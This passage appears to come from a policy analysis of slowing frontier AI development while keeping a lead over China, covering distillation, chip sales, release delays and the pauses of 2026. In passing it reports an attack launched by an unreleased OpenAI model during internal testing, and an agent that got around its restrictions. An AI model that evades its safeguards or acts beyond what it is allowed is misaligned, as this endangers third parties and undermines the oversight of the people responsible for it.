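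AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* argues that the change would probably not be quick. Chinese laboratories have made important discoveries about efficiency, but mostly to build products that resemble American ones and tend to appear four to six months later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. A company that has organised its work around catching up would have to choose its own direction, and every wrong choice would waste some of its scarce computing power. This suggests a delay, though nobody has measured how long it would be.

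The US might want both a longer lead over China and Chinese progress that slows when American progress does, but these goals conflict. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those derived from the US, and considers how the gap would look if American companies slowed. It identifies distillation as a problem that may be both large and fixable. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lead, but Chinese progress would then be mostly homegrown and would no longer slow when American progress did. A government therefore can't count on both a 13-month lead and followers who slow down with the leader.

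Chip supply could change faster than research habits. Doubling Chinese compute affects the balance as much as halving American compute. If Beijing let its companies buy the million H200s that the January rule might have allowed, they would add about half to China's end-of-2025 stock of compute. That equals almost two months of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Pacing could make such sales more likely. 80,000 Hours argues that American customers now buy the chips kept from China, and Amazon says it cannot meet demand. If a limit on training reduced that demand, chipmakers would have more to gain from selling to China. 80,000 Hours also points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while insisting that every month counted.

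Parrack considers whether China might pool its compute in one project while American companies remained separate. On current figures, China would have little to pool. Parrack puts the American advantage at 9 to 1, and the Hindustan Times reports that American technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined.

Release delays have a different weakness, because a company can keep improving its internal models where the public can't see them. *America First* counts this in favour of delays, since slower releases need not slow progress much, but it is a serious drawback for safety. The July attack came from an unreleased OpenAI model in an internal test, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented it. Developers would also hold more valuable secrets for longer. Parrack warns that developers are not on track to protect their models against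 a foreign state, and a stolen model would give a rival the whole lead at once.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 provide a small test of slowing the leading developers. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total, including time lost to failed training runs.

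Anthropic then slowed down, although no incident had forced it to. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and La Nación reports that it moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. It also paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

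Not all American rivals waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. This is consistent with the idea that a voluntary pause by one company lets its domestic rivals gain ground. But Google had presumably started developing those models before the pauses, and its self-reported first place on one index is weak evidence that the overall order changed.

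Chinese developers did not visibly catch up. In late November Tom's Hardware reported that their lag might be growing. That fits the idea that followers slow down when the leader does, but American companies also made their models harder to distil during the same months, which could explain the lag at least as well.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers because of the pauses. The large American laboratories had been losing share on OpenRouter since January, so a further loss in the autumn would not by itself show that the pauses were responsible.

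The episode was too short to have a measurable effect. A two-week pause should set a developer back about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the error in a single score is often three points either way. Anthropic's six-week pause would set it back about a point and a half, and the effect will show only once the delayed model is out. OpenAI's pauses were also partial, and it began to release GPT-6 Astra between them.

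Parrack, by contrast, argues that if haste caused the incidents that forced OpenAI to pause, the company might have lost no time by working at a steadier pace. This is plausible for a company that has to cancel a release, but it depends on whether slower work would have prevented the failures, which nobody can test. Anthropic also had incidents, though they were less severe.

### How large a lead is enough?

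On a visit to Washington, several people told Qian that stricter export controls would put the US further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, no one had a clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks, yet people keep finding other reasons to fear that China is catching up. "Get ahead first" could therefore become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

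Qian examines several of these reasons. One is that Chinese researchers are returning home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Another is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power doesn't supply the missing chips. A third is data, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries pre-train on much the same internet, and the specialised data that post-training needs is more developed in the US.

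The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives electricity more weight. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the US, and would have almost every other advantage if it solved its compute shortage. The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different periods. Spare electricity would matter a great deal in a contest that lasted until China could make enough chips, but very little during a slowdown of a year or two.

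Amodei takes the view that Qian criticises. He calls keeping the lead as large as possible a key part of pacing, because it provides the breathing room to slow down. Anthropic adds that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Amodei is right at least that a larger lead gives more room to slow down, since a year's freeze that would use up a seven-month lead would leave five months of a 12-month one.

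Bauschard (2026) challenges this in *The Race to What?*, asking which capabilities the lead refers to, how a small advantage in models would become military dominance, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If China treated AI as a military emergency, the extra months would add less safety than they seem to.

The US can widen its lead by holding the follower back with chip controls or by developing AI faster itself, but faster development gives the follower better models to learn from and uses up the time that pacing is meant to create. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* goes further, arguing that Anthropic's effort to lead induces other companies to race.

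A government could make Qian's question answerable by first choosing a specific slowdown. In the simple model, halving training compute once would set the leading developers back about three months. With another three months allowed for error in measuring the lag, they would need a lead of six months, slightly less than their present lead. A year's freeze would set them back seven months, so with the same allowance it would require a lead of about ten months, or good evidence that followers would slow down too.
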